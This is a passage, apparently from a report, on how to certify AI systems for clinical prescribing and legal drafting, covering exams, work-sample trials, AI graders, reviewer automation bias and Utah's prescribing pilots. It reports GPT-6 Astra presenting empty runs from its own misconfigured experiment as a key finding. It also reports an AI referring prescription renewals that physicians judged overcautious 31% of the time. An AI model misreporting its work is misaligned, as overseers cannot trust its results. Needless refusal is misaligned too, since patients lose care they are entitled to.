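Suppose a system answers 285 of 300 questions correctly, a score of 95%. If the questions are a random sample from a larger pool, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(.95 × .05 / 300) ≈ .025,

or about 2.5 percentage points. The system would probably score between 92.5% and 97.5% on the whole pool. Small differences between good systems are therefore hard to establish. Among Zhao and colleagues' ten models, the best answered 318 of the 319 guideline questions correctly and the worst 311, and even their margins of error overlapped.

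The score is not useful for judging whether the system meets the clinic's limit of 1 serious error per 1,000 requests. A system exactly at the limit has a 74% chance (.999³⁰⁰) of completing 300 cases without a serious error. A system that makes five times as many serious errors still has a 22% chance. Even after 300 cases with no serious error, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10 per 1,000. These calculations assume that the exam questions resemble the clinic's requests, and most exam questions do not.

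A high average score can hide a complete failure on dangerous cases if those cases are rare. McKinney and colleagues give the example of a condition that appears in 5% of medical notes. A model that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time and misses every patient who has the condition. The certifier should therefore include enough dangerous cases in the exam to measure reliably how many the system catches, and report that figure separately.

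### The case for exams

Most of the evidence against exams is evidence against relying on a pass, and a fail can be much more informative. In an invented example, 20 of 100 systems are fit for the job, and the exam passes 19 of those and 60 of the 80 unfit ones. Only 24% of the 79 systems that pass are fit, but 95% of the 21 that fail are unfit. The certifier has avoided trying out 20 unfit systems and rejected only one that was fit. An exam can't screen out many unfit systems if nearly every model passes it. The questions also have to match the job, since a system that only renews prescriptions for blood pressure tablets may do that well without knowing any surgery.

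An exam gives every candidate the same questions and can cover a wide range of topics. Zhao and colleagues' guideline questions span 15 medical specialties. Examiners can also include as many rare drug interactions as they want, while a clinic might wait years to see one.

Alaa and colleagues criticize MedQA but expect benchmarks to remain the easiest way to test new models, because most researchers cannot install a model in a hospital. They propose that hospitals check public benchmarks against their own records and publish only the results, so that no patient data leave the hospital. Developers could then choose the exams that best predicted performance in hospitals like the ones they hope to supply.

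The low cost of exams is especially useful after a certificate has been issued, because developers update their models often. A certifier can give each new version a fresh set of questions on the day it is released. If the new version does worse, the certifier can suspend the certificate before the change harms anyone. If it does as well, the certifier still has to decide whether the change is large enough to require new tests on real work.

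## Testing with samples of the real work

Exam questions usually state the problem, but a person handling a request to renew a prescription gets a short message attached to a long record and has to work out whether there is a problem at all. A work-sample trial includes this part of the job. The certifier gives the AI system complete files and the tools it would have at work, and experts grade what it produces. Work samples predict people's performance only about as well as exams do, but they matter more for AI systems.

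### How medical schools test practical skill

Medical schools used to examine students on whichever patients happened to be on the ward, so one student might get a simpler case and a more lenient examiner than another. In 1975 Harden and colleagues described a fairer method, the objective structured clinical examination. Candidates move through a series of stations, each with a set task, and at some of them an examiner marks a checklist. One station might ask for a diagnosis of chest pain, and the next for an explanation of how to use an inhaler. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) reviews the examination alongside other work-sample tests.

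Some stations use standardised patients, people trained to present the same history to every candidate. If the actor mentions a penicillin allergy only when asked, examiners can see which candidates ask. American licensing exams have also used software that presents a patient and automatically scores what the candidate does.

A high total score can hide a dangerous omission here too. Peh and colleagues cite a 2008 study of one medical school in which many students with high overall marks missed actions essential to patient safety. Some licensing exams therefore fail any candidate who makes certain critical errors, whatever their other marks. The clinic needs the same rule for its serious errors.

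### Building the trial

The task table from the clinic's job analysis lists the kinds of request the trial must cover. The simplest source of cases is a run of consecutive past requests. McKinney and colleagues recommend consecutive cases because they include the ambiguous patients people tend to leave out when they pick good examples. Published case reports are a poor substitute because they are tidy and the model may have trained on them.

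Consecutive requests contain few dangerous ones, so the certifier should add more of those and then correct for having done so. Suppose the trial has 400 cases. Half come from the 10% of requests that need a person, and half from the other 90%. The system makes four serious errors in the difficult half and none in the ordinary half. Its raw rate is 10 per 1,000, but the estimate for the clinic's real mix is

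.10 × (4/200) + .90 × (0/200) = .002,

or 2 per 1,000. This is twice the clinic's limit. With only four errors, though, the difficult cases alone could plausibly contribute anything from 0.5 to 5 per 1,000, and the ordinary ones may contain errors that 200 cases were too few to reveal.

Some files should be incomplete or misleading. The certifier can copy a real file and remove the latest hospital letter, add an old medication list that contradicts the current one, or add a message from the patient saying that a doctor has already approved a higher dose. The system should also be tested on the original of each altered file, because a system that hands both versions over to a person may just be cautious, while one that hands over only the altered version has noticed the problem.

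The files must also contain only information recorded before the decision. McKinney and colleagues warn about records that give away the answer. For example, the notes used to test whether a model can identify sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, might already show that the patient received antibiotics. In the clinic's files, the giveaway might be a later note that a doctor refused the renewal because a blood test was overdue.

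Tools and time limits should match the job for everyone who takes part. If pharmacists normally look up interactions in a database, they should have it during the trial, and the AI system should have the same database and reasoning time it will have after certification.

Graders should not know whether a person or an AI system did the work. Removing names is rarely enough, because AI systems often write longer and more evenly formatted text. An assistant can copy every decision into the same form, which works well for renewals but can't hide the style of a draft claim. The certifier can at least ask the graders to guess who wrote each draft. If they are right about half the time, they can't tell the difference, but if they are right 90% of the time, their opinions of AI may have influenced the grades.

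The graders also need a written rubric and practice on sample cases before they grade the real ones. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, recommend items with yes-or-no answers, weights that depend on the case, and limits on safety failures that no other marks can offset. Graders are less likely to disagree about "Identifies that the kidney test is overdue" than about "shows good judgement". The paper describes a study by Ismail and colleagues of five deliberately difficult clinical scenarios. Models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those that clinicians had marked as essential for safety. An unweighted checklist would have counted both kinds of criteria equally.

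The certifier should write all of this down, including the pass mark and the number of cases, before seeing any results. Otherwise it is too easy to find a reason afterwards to exclude an embarrassing case.

### What the main AI trials found

Microsoft's trial of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, comes closest to a clinical examination. In a simulation, the system starts with a little information about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until it is ready to make a diagnosis. Several simulated doctors debate the case before the system answers. The trial also adds up the estimated cost of the tests, so a system that orders every test will score poorly on cost even if its diagnosis is correct.

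Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied the October 2026 publication in *Science* of tests comparing the AI system MAI-DxO with physicians. The hardest part used 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% correctly, compared with 36% for general physicians who could use textbooks and internet searches. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

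MAI-DxO's advantage over physicians depended heavily on the tools the physicians were allowed to use. Physicians without reference materials got only 22% of the hardest cases right, according to an account on a Korean news site by 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. MAI-DxO was 3.8 times as accurate as those physicians and 2.3 times as accurate as physicians with references. An earlier announcement, King and Nori's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025), had put its accuracy at more than four times that of physicians.

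박 also reports an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that the trial compared the system with generalists, while hospitals send such difficult cases to specialists or teams. This objection applies less to the emergency cases, where a generalist is often the doctor available. The larger limitation is that the trial was a simulation. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the trial did not establish any effect on patients, and Microsoft has planned a hospital study.

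Other trials cover office work. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI had experienced professionals in 44 occupations write tasks based on their own work, each with the necessary files. Other professionals in the same occupation compared an AI system's product with a human expert's without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or called a tie. In the first results, the best model won or tied just under half the time. OpenAI later reported about 71% for GPT-5.2, a December 2025 model that newer ones have since replaced.

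GDPval includes blind comparisons of legal work, since lawyers are one of its 44 occupations, but its public set contains only five tasks per occupation, far too few to judge whether a system can draft debt claims. *APEX Benchmarks*, from Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, includes longer tasks in corporate law, banking and consulting, which the models carry out with ordinary office software. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 75.5%, give or take 4.7 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 has 73.5%, so the order of the two is uncertain. The ranking compares models only with each other, so a law firm cannot tell from it how a junior lawyer would have scored.

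The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) used 240 paid projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The projects had taken about 29 hours on average. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. In the first results, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The systems tested are now more than a year old, so the figure is mainly useful for showing how much lower a score can be when the projects are long and a client has to accept the whole product.

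Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. The October round had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each of six models received a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get, and had one attempt without human help. The best two met 65% of the rubric on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

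One failure shows why 65% may be worth less than it seems. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set the length limit for their answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the empty results as a key finding about the models' abilities. Much of the experiment may have been sound, but its conclusion was wrong and would have misled a reader who trusted it.

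*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports results for newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. None of the six models met the staff standard on any task, but two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level Epoch expects of a contractor.

### Why the trials disagree

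Someone who read only about MAI-DxO could conclude that AI systems already outperform professionals, and someone who read only about Epoch's trial could conclude that they cannot do a single professional task. The trials measured different things:

| Trial | Typical task | Standard | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | Diagnose one difficult patient | The known diagnosis | 83%, against 36% for physicians |
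| GDPval | Produce one document, with the files supplied | An expert's preference between two products | Just under 50% wins or ties in 2025, later about 71% |
| Remote Labor Index | Complete a freelance project | Acceptance by a reasonable client | 2.5% in 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Do a piece of staff work with a new employee's context | Everything Epoch requires of its staff | 82% of the rubric, no task passed |

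Task length explains some of the difference. Suppose a system completes each step of a task correctly 98% of the time and never corrects a mistake. It will finish a five-step task without error 90% of the time, but a 35-step task only 49% of the time. Real systems do correct some of their mistakes, so this calculation exaggerates the decline. A certifier should still include tasks as long as those in the job, because a high score on short tasks does not guarantee a high score on long ones.

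Missing context also makes tasks harder. GDPval supplied the relevant files and explained what was wanted. GPT-5 did worse when given shorter instructions that left out some of the context. Hong and colleagues likewise found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on those that required them to infer from examples what Epoch wanted. Most of the clinic's renewals are well defined, but the law firm's claims are less so, because a client may not mention a part payment unless asked.

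Preferring one piece of work to another is also different from finding it acceptable. Suppose experts compare 100 draft claims from an AI system with 100 from lawyers. They prefer the system's draft 80 times because it is clearer, but its other 20 drafts name the wrong debtor, so nobody should use the system. Another system might narrowly lose all 100 comparisons to an outstanding lawyer and still be fit for the job. For a certificate, graders should therefore first judge each piece of work against the standard. Comparing it with people's work afterwards is useful for checking that competent people would meet that standard.

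Epoch's standard may be of that kind. Its staff can ask colleagues questions and revise their drafts, and a new employee's first unaided attempt might also fail. The choice of tasks also lowered the results. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This is sensible for tracking progress, but if researchers keep dropping the tasks AI systems can do, the systems will keep failing the ones that remain.

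Researchers also disagree about which occupations to test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) criticises GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, and prefers fields where the best models will matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity. Neither way of choosing fields helps a clinic, which needs a trial built from its own task table.

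### Checking the graders

Experts disagree about how good a piece of work is more than a single percentage suggests. Jiang and colleagues cite studies of one scheme for grading doctors' written reasoning, in which reliability ranged from .53 to .64 for different parts of the score. A revised version reached .84, so a better rubric can make grading much more reliable.

The largest recent set of grades is GRAND-ROUNDS, from *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026). It contains 9,217 grades that 11 physicians gave to answers by 160 clinicians and nine AI models. Agreement between physicians was 95% on one set of questions about managing patients, but 67% on a set of diagnostic cases with a 19-point rubric, where graders had many more ways to differ.

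Raw agreement can be misleading when most of the work is good. Suppose two lawyers each pass 95% of drafts. If they decided at random, they would still agree on about 90.5% of drafts (.95² + .05²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the lawyers actually agree on 92% of drafts, kappa is .015/.095, or about .16. They rarely identify the same bad drafts, which is what the certifier needs them to do. The certifier should report kappa along with raw agreement, and include enough bad drafts in the sample to test whether graders notice them.

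Graders also differ in severity. Two lawyers may rank ten drafts in the same order while one passes eight and the other passes three. Peh and colleagues describe statistical models that estimate each grader's severity separately from the quality of the work, and note that severity can change over time. These models require graders to score some of the same work. If one lawyer grades all the AI system's drafts and another grades all the human ones, nobody can tell whether a difference in scores comes from the drafts or from the lawyers' strictness.

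Expert grading is expensive. If two pharmacists each spend five minutes on each of 3,000 decisions, they will need 500 hours between them. The main reason to use AI graders is to avoid this expense, and Buckley and colleagues tested three leading models as graders. On the diagnostic cases with the 19-point rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with physicians 68% of the time, about as often as physicians agreed with each other. GPT-5 agreed with physicians 30% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 28%. Gemini gave the same answers an average score of 74%, compared with 59% from GPT-5 and 57% from Claude. With a pass mark of 70%, the answers would have passed if Gemini had graded them and failed if either of the other models had.

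No constant correction would bring Claude's grades into line with physicians', because it was 17 points harsher than they were on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 4 points more lenient on emergency cases. The researchers found no consistent tendency for a model to favour its own answers, although they could not test for this on the emergency cases. Giving a smaller model five graded examples in its instructions improved its grading of some tasks and worsened that of others. Training the same model on 2 to 46 graded cases per task worked better, raising its agreement with physicians by 4 to 15 points. On the emergency cases, though, kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, fell from .68 to .60 while raw agreement rose.

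A certifier that wants to use an AI grader should have at least two experts independently grade a sample of the work from each kind of task, then compare the AI's grades with theirs on agreement, kappa and average severity. It should also test the grader on work with planted errors, such as a pharmacist's fluent, well-organised decision that overlooks a fatal interaction, which the grader must fail. Another test is to pad a correct decision with irrelevant detail. If the grade rises, the grader is rewarding length. The certifier needs to repeat these checks whenever the grading model changes. Experts should still review every case in which the AI grader flags a possible serious error, along with a random sample of the rest.

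A bad rubric can produce misleading scores even when the grader is good. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the opening of each of 50 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* after the model's main training had ended. With about 40 words of text, out of more than 1,000, it "solved" 42% of the cases when any of its ten suggested diagnoses counted, and 12% when only its leading diagnosis counted. Given a similarly short extract, it earned at least 80% of the available marks on four of five questions about managing patients, perhaps because the questions themselves contained the important details.

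The trained AI grader marked these answers and may have learned some leniency from the physicians. Still, the experiment suggests that a certifier can easily check any work sample by running the system on files with most of the record removed. If the system still scores well, the sample is not measuring whether it reads the record.

### How many cases are enough

Shavelson, Baxter and Gao (1993) found in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* that students' scores on practical tasks depended heavily on which tasks they were given, and that success on one task only weakly predicted success on the next. This was a serious obstacle for researchers in the early 1990s, who hoped that practical tasks would give a fuller picture of students' abilities than written tests. Peh and colleagues call the finding the most important empirical result for performance assessment.

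The formula that Peh and colleagues give for the reliability of such a test shows what to do about it:

reliability = C / (C + T/n + G/k + E/(nk)).

C is the variance from real differences between candidates, T is the variance from different candidates doing well on different tasks, G is the variance from graders favouring different candidates, and E is the remaining variance. There are n tasks and k graders. Suppose C is 1, T is 3, G is 0.2 and E is 1. A single task marked by one grader has a reliability of .19. Having ten graders mark that task raises the reliability only to .24, but having one grader mark ten tasks raises it to .63. A certifier with a fixed number of grades should usually use them to cover more tasks, with enough double grading to check that the graders agree.

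AI systems are at least as likely as people to be good at some tasks and bad at others. According to Kan and colleagues, GPT-6.2 Astra leads their benchmark overall but is bad at software engineering. A certifier who happened to choose mostly software tasks would get a much worse impression of it than one who chose none.

Counting cases can also give a false sense of precision. If a system gets 90% of 200 independent cases right, the standard error, the typical distance between such an estimate and the true rate, is

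√(.90 × .10 / 200) = .021,

or 2.1 percentage points. Now suppose the 200 cases come from 20 patients with ten requests each. A system that misreads one patient's record may get all ten wrong, so they provide less information than ten separate patients would. With groups of m cases and a correlation of ρ between results in the same group, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). For m = 10 and ρ = .2, this is √2.8, or 1.67, and the standard error becomes about 3.5 points. The margin of error goes from about 4 points to about 7, and the 200 cases are worth only 71 independent ones.

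The certifier can also group test cases by doctor, drug or original record, because cases that share one of these tend to produce the same mistakes. If it creates ten versions of each of 20 debt claims, it can test well how the system responds to the changes between versions, but the test still covers only 20 kinds of client.

### Simulated clients and real ones

So far the files have contained everything the client had to say, but in many jobs part of the skill is getting the client to say it. A trial can simulate the client with an actor or another language model, which is cheap and gives every candidate the same conversation. Research on students offers some support for simulation. Peh and colleagues cite two studies that compared students solving problems with human partners and with computer partners. Problem-solving scores were similar, although in one study students got higher marks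 for collaboration when their partner was a computer.

An Oxford trial found a much larger gap when members of the public used AI systems for medical advice. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical situations, such as a sudden severe headache after a night out, and asked them what might be wrong and whether to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, most often an internet search.

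When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 35%, and were no better than the control group at choosing what to do. Participants often left out important details, and sometimes the model mentioned the right condition but the participant did not act on it.

The researchers also repeated the test with a language model playing the participants. The simulated participants did considerably better than the real people, so a trial with simulated clients would have made the systems seem safer than they were. The three models tested are old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The real participants were imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe it differently. But neither point is a reason for a certifier to assume that the gap has closed.

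How much this matters depends on the job. For most of the clinic's renewals, the important facts are in the record, so a trial on files covers nearly all the work. About 150 of every 1,000 requests come with a message from the patient, and the certifier should recruit people of different ages and levels of education to write these messages in their own words. The law firm faces a bigger problem if it wants the AI system to interview clients as well as draft their claims. It could give volunteers a folder of invoices and a story about an unpaid debt, let the system interview them, and have lawyers check the draft against the folder. Volunteers may forget to mention a part payment or be embarrassed about a missing contract, so the interviews would test whether the system can find out what a client leaves out, which a trial on complete files can't test.

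## Testing under supervision on the job

Even a trial with volunteer clients covers only situations that somebody arranged. Supervised probation covers the rest. The people who check the AI system's decisions let it act more freely as its record improves. Doctors train this way, and Utah is now doing much the same with several AI systems that renew or issue prescriptions.

### What the first years of teaching show

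Hiring research has no trustworthy average for how well trial periods predict later performance. Teaching offers better evidence, because many schools test their pupils every year and researchers can use the results to assess teachers. In *Identifying Effective Teachers Using Performance on the Job*, Gordon, Kane and Staiger (2006) did this for Los Angeles primary schools by comparing each teacher's pupils with others who had similar backgrounds and earlier scores. Certified teachers did hardly any better than uncertified ones, but teachers' early results helped predict their later ones. The researchers ranked teachers on their first two years and then looked at the third. Pupils of the top quarter gained about 5 percentile points on comparable pupils, and pupils of the bottom quarter lost about 5.

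In *Searching for Effective Teachers with Imperfect Information*, Staiger and Rockoff (2010) asked how schools should use such results. One year's results are noisy, since a good teacher may have a difficult class. Even so, their simulation favored dismissing about 80% of new teachers after the first year, because a weak teacher with a permanent post may teach badly for decades. The simulation assumes that schools can find equally promising replacements, which is doubtful if recruits know that four in five of them will lose the job.

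These figures describe differences between people, so they do not predict how much a certifier would learn from an AI system's first months. The method is more useful because the researchers measured results instead of asking supervisors for their impressions, and seriously considered whether most candidates should fail. By contrast, the supervisors Schmidt and Hunter described lowered the standard to avoid dismissing anyone.

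### Entrusting one task at a time

Medical training allows for partial trust, whereas a school either gives a teacher a permanent post or does not. Ten Cate (2005), in *Entrustability of professional activities and competency-based training*, proposed dividing a doctor's work into units that a supervisor can hand over when the trainee is ready. Medical schools now call these units entrustable professional activities. Trainees usually move through five levels for each activity: watching, acting with a supervisor present, acting with a supervisor on call, acting alone, and supervising others. The same trainee might take patients' histories alone but need a supervisor in the room to insert a chest drain.

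The clinic that wants to automate prescription renewals could treat each group of medicines as a separate activity. A system might renew blood pressure tablets on its own while a pharmacist still approves every blood thinner renewal.

*Point-of-Care Assessment of Medical Trainee Competence for Independent Clinical Work* (Kennedy et al., 2008) found that supervisors judge trainees on whether they are conscientious, tell the truth and know when to ask for help, as well as on skill. People form such opinions by working together for months. With an AI system, a certifier should measure these qualities directly, by counting how many requests the system handed over out of those that needed a person, and by comparing the reasons it wrote down with the patient's record.

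### Four stages of supervision

An AI system can start one step earlier than a trainee, by making decisions that nobody acts on.

| Stage | What the certifier learns | Who bears the risk | What moves the system up | What moves it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running beside staff | How often it errs on real, unselected requests | No patient bears a new risk, because staff decide as before | Serious errors are shown to be below the limit | Too many serious errors return it to the developer |
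| Approval before action | How patients answer its questions and how staff use its advice | Patients whose reviewer misses an error | The record stays good and reviewers catch planted errors | A serious error recurs in similar cases |
| Review after action | How it performs when nobody corrects it first | Patients it gets wrong, until the review | The record stays good without corrections | A serious error recurs, or reviews fall behind |
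| Sampled checks | Whether its performance changes | Patients outside the sample, perhaps for months | This is the last stage | A serious error recurs, or hand-overs change without explanation |

During silent running, staff should not see the system's decisions, or they may start to copy them. The certifier should not treat the staff's decisions as the right answers either. Independent pharmacists need to judge every disagreement and also a random sample of the agreements, since staff and system can make the same mistake. They need to work quickly, because they have to warn the clinic if they find that a doctor has just renewed a dangerous prescription that the system would have refused.

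Silent running cannot show how patients would answer the system's questions, because the system has no contact with patients until the stage in which a person approves each decision. Review speed matters in the third stage because a pharmacist who checks renewals within an hour can stop many of them before the patient collects the medicine, while one who checks weekly will usually be too late. Once checks become occasional, the sample should include refusals and hand-overs as well as renewals, because wrongly refusing an epilepsy medicine is also a serious error.

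A single serious error should not automatically send a system back a stage. A system exactly at the clinic's limit of 1 serious error per 1,000 requests would make about 40 a year, so such a rule would eventually send back every acceptable system. A better response is to suspend that kind of request at once and test the system on the same case and several close variants. If the error recurs, every copy of the system shares the fault, and the system should go back a stage. If it does not recur, it still counts towards the total. The certifier should remove a system altogether if the developer cannot fix a recurring fault or changes the system without saying so. These rules need to be in writing before probation starts, because people who have spent months hoping that the system will pass may set them too leniently.

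### The rule of three

Suppose reviewers check n independent cases and find no serious errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, and for large n it is approximately

p = 3/n.

The second column of this table assumes that reviewers catch every serious error, and the third that they catch half.

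| Cases with no serious error found | Upper limit per 1,000, all caught | Upper limit per 1,000, half caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 60 |
| 500 | 6 | 12 |
| 1,250 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 2 |
| 6,000 | 0.5 | 1 |

If its reviewers make no mistakes, the clinic needs 3,000 clean cases to support its limit of 1 in 1,000. It receives about 770 requests a week, so it could collect the cases in four weeks of silent running. Collecting as many for a group of medicines that accounts for 5% of requests would take 18 months. For such groups, the clinic may have to keep requiring a person's approval indefinitely.

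Requiring a perfect record also fails many good systems. A system that makes 0.5 serious errors per 1,000 cases, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without one. A longer test can allow a few errors and still be strict. Suppose the clinic checks 10,000 cases, which takes three months instead of one, and accepts up to four serious errors. A system exactly at the limit then passes about 3% of the time, but one at half the limit still passes only 44% of the time.

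Sampling is much less effective at detecting rare errors. At 1 serious error per 1,000, a weekly sample of 50 has about a 5% chance of containing one (1 − .999⁵⁰). Suppose a software change raises the rate to 5 per 1,000, or about four a week at the clinic. The sample would contain a serious error in 22% of weeks, and reviewers who catch half of the serious errors they see would notice one in about 12% of weeks. They would take more than eight weeks, on average, to find the first, and by then the system would have made about 33 serious errors. Sampling is therefore a poor way to find out whether a system is safe, though it can confirm that nothing has changed drastically.

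### What reviewers miss

People who check a machine's work tend to accept its answer too readily, a habit known as automation bias. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012), a review that covers computer advice to clinicians, pooled earlier experiments and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice.

Experience only partly protects people from following an AI system's wrong suggestions. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right on 82% of scans when the suggestion was correct and on about 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

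Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI. Each worked through six cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the answers. Those doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for the others. The study was small, and real advice would seldom be wrong half the time, but such frequent errors ought to have made the doctors more suspicious.

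Rare errors may be harder to catch. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled airport baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading a medical record is a different task, but the clinic's reviewers would be in a similar position. If a system is at the clinic's limit for serious errors, a pharmacist who checks 100 of its decisions a day will see one about every ten working days. If the system improves, serious errors will become rarer, and the pharmacist will have even less reason to expect one.

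Tiredness may add to this. Linder and colleagues (2014), in *Time of Day and the Decision to Prescribe Antibiotics*, studied visits to primary care doctors for respiratory infections. The odds of an antibiotic prescription were 26% higher in the fourth hour of a session than in the first. The study could not rule out that differences between early and late patients contributed, but the pattern is consistent with doctors choosing the easier option more often as a session goes on.

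Errors that reviewers miss affect the evidence as well as the patients. If reviewers catch a share s of serious errors, the upper limit on the rate of such errors after n cases with none recorded is 3/(ns), so it doubles when they catch half. Inattentive review distorts agreement rates even more, because a reviewer who approves everything without reading it produces 100% agreement. A certifier that promotes systems for high agreement may therefore be rewarding inattentive supervision.

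The clinic can estimate s by planting errors among the real decisions and using software to block any planted prescription that a reviewer approves. If reviewers catch 20 of 40 planted errors, the estimate is 50%, with a margin of about 15 percentage points, so the cautious assumption is 35%. The clinic would then need about 8,600 clean cases instead of 3,000. Reviewers can also decide some cases before they see the system's answer, which takes longer but prevents the system from influencing their opinion.

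### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah lets companies test AI systems under contracts that temporarily suspend particular state rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The company signed in October 2025 and opened the service in January 2026. Legion Health and Nolla Health later agreed to similar stages. Nolla's AI issues new prescriptions for acne.

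| Company | Physician approves first | Physician reviews afterwards | Later checks | Required agreement with physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic (original terms) | 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals a month | Measured, but the contract sets no figure |
| Legion Health | 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health | 100 patients | Up to about the 500th patient | Regular samples | At least 95% |

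Published accounts of Nolla's terms differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a second stage of 500 patients with daily reviews, followed by weekly checks of a sample. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) describes a second stage of 400 patients with weekly reviews, after which a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* also describes weekly and then monthly reviews, and states that two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. To advance, a system like Nolla's must also never have missed a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that rules out automatic treatment. A severe adverse event returns the system to full physician review.

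By the rule of three, if reviewers find no serious errors in 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 such cases, it could be as high as 0.6%. Those rates might be tolerable for Nolla, whose chief executive told reporters that the eight approved treatments can cause only local irritation or dryness, but not for Doctronic, whose list includes blood thinners and heart medicines. Even if reviewers found no serious errors among Doctronic's first 1,250 patients, and missed none, the rate could still be as high as 2.4 per 1,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a weaker second stage, in which the company samples 10% of cases. If it checked 100 of 1,000 cases and found no serious errors, the rate could still be as high as 3%, compared with 0.3% if it had checked all 1,000.

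The original terms also let Doctronic advance after 250 patients in total, which is little more than one patient on average for each of the roughly 190 medicines on the list. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since changed the rule so that each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. It also removed two medicines from the list, including the heart drug flecainide. Advancing by group is close to the medical model of entrusting one activity at a time, although 250 prescriptions without an error are still consistent with an error rate of 1.2% in each group.

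Utah published results from Doctronic's first five months in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a physician, who considered this overcautious 31% of the time. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's view that overcaution in a new system is "appropriate and welcome".

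The 97% figure is biased upward, because a second opinion could turn a disagreement into an agreement but not the reverse. The first physicians approved 91 of every 100 renewals. If second physicians had also reviewed those 91 and rejected five, both physicians would have approved only 86. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI had failed to ask about a new symptom, the reviewer might not have noticed the omission.

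Some of that information comes only from a record or an examination. A critic quoted by Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more blood pressure tablets, but Doctronic's AI cannot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether to require access to patients' existing health records. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides for the state's medical board, lists better record access among the planned improvements.

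The same slides report that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is a fairer comparison than measuring the AI's 91% against a perfect 100%, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, in its *Regulatory Relief Process*, now expects companies to publish a measured rate of disagreement between people. But the severity of each disagreement matters more than the number. Two reviewers might disagree mostly about whether to order a routine blood test, while the AI's few disagreements could include one over a fatal drug interaction. About three months after launch, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the state knew of no serious safety incidents, and that Doctronic's own analyses rated the disagreements from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. The state also acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

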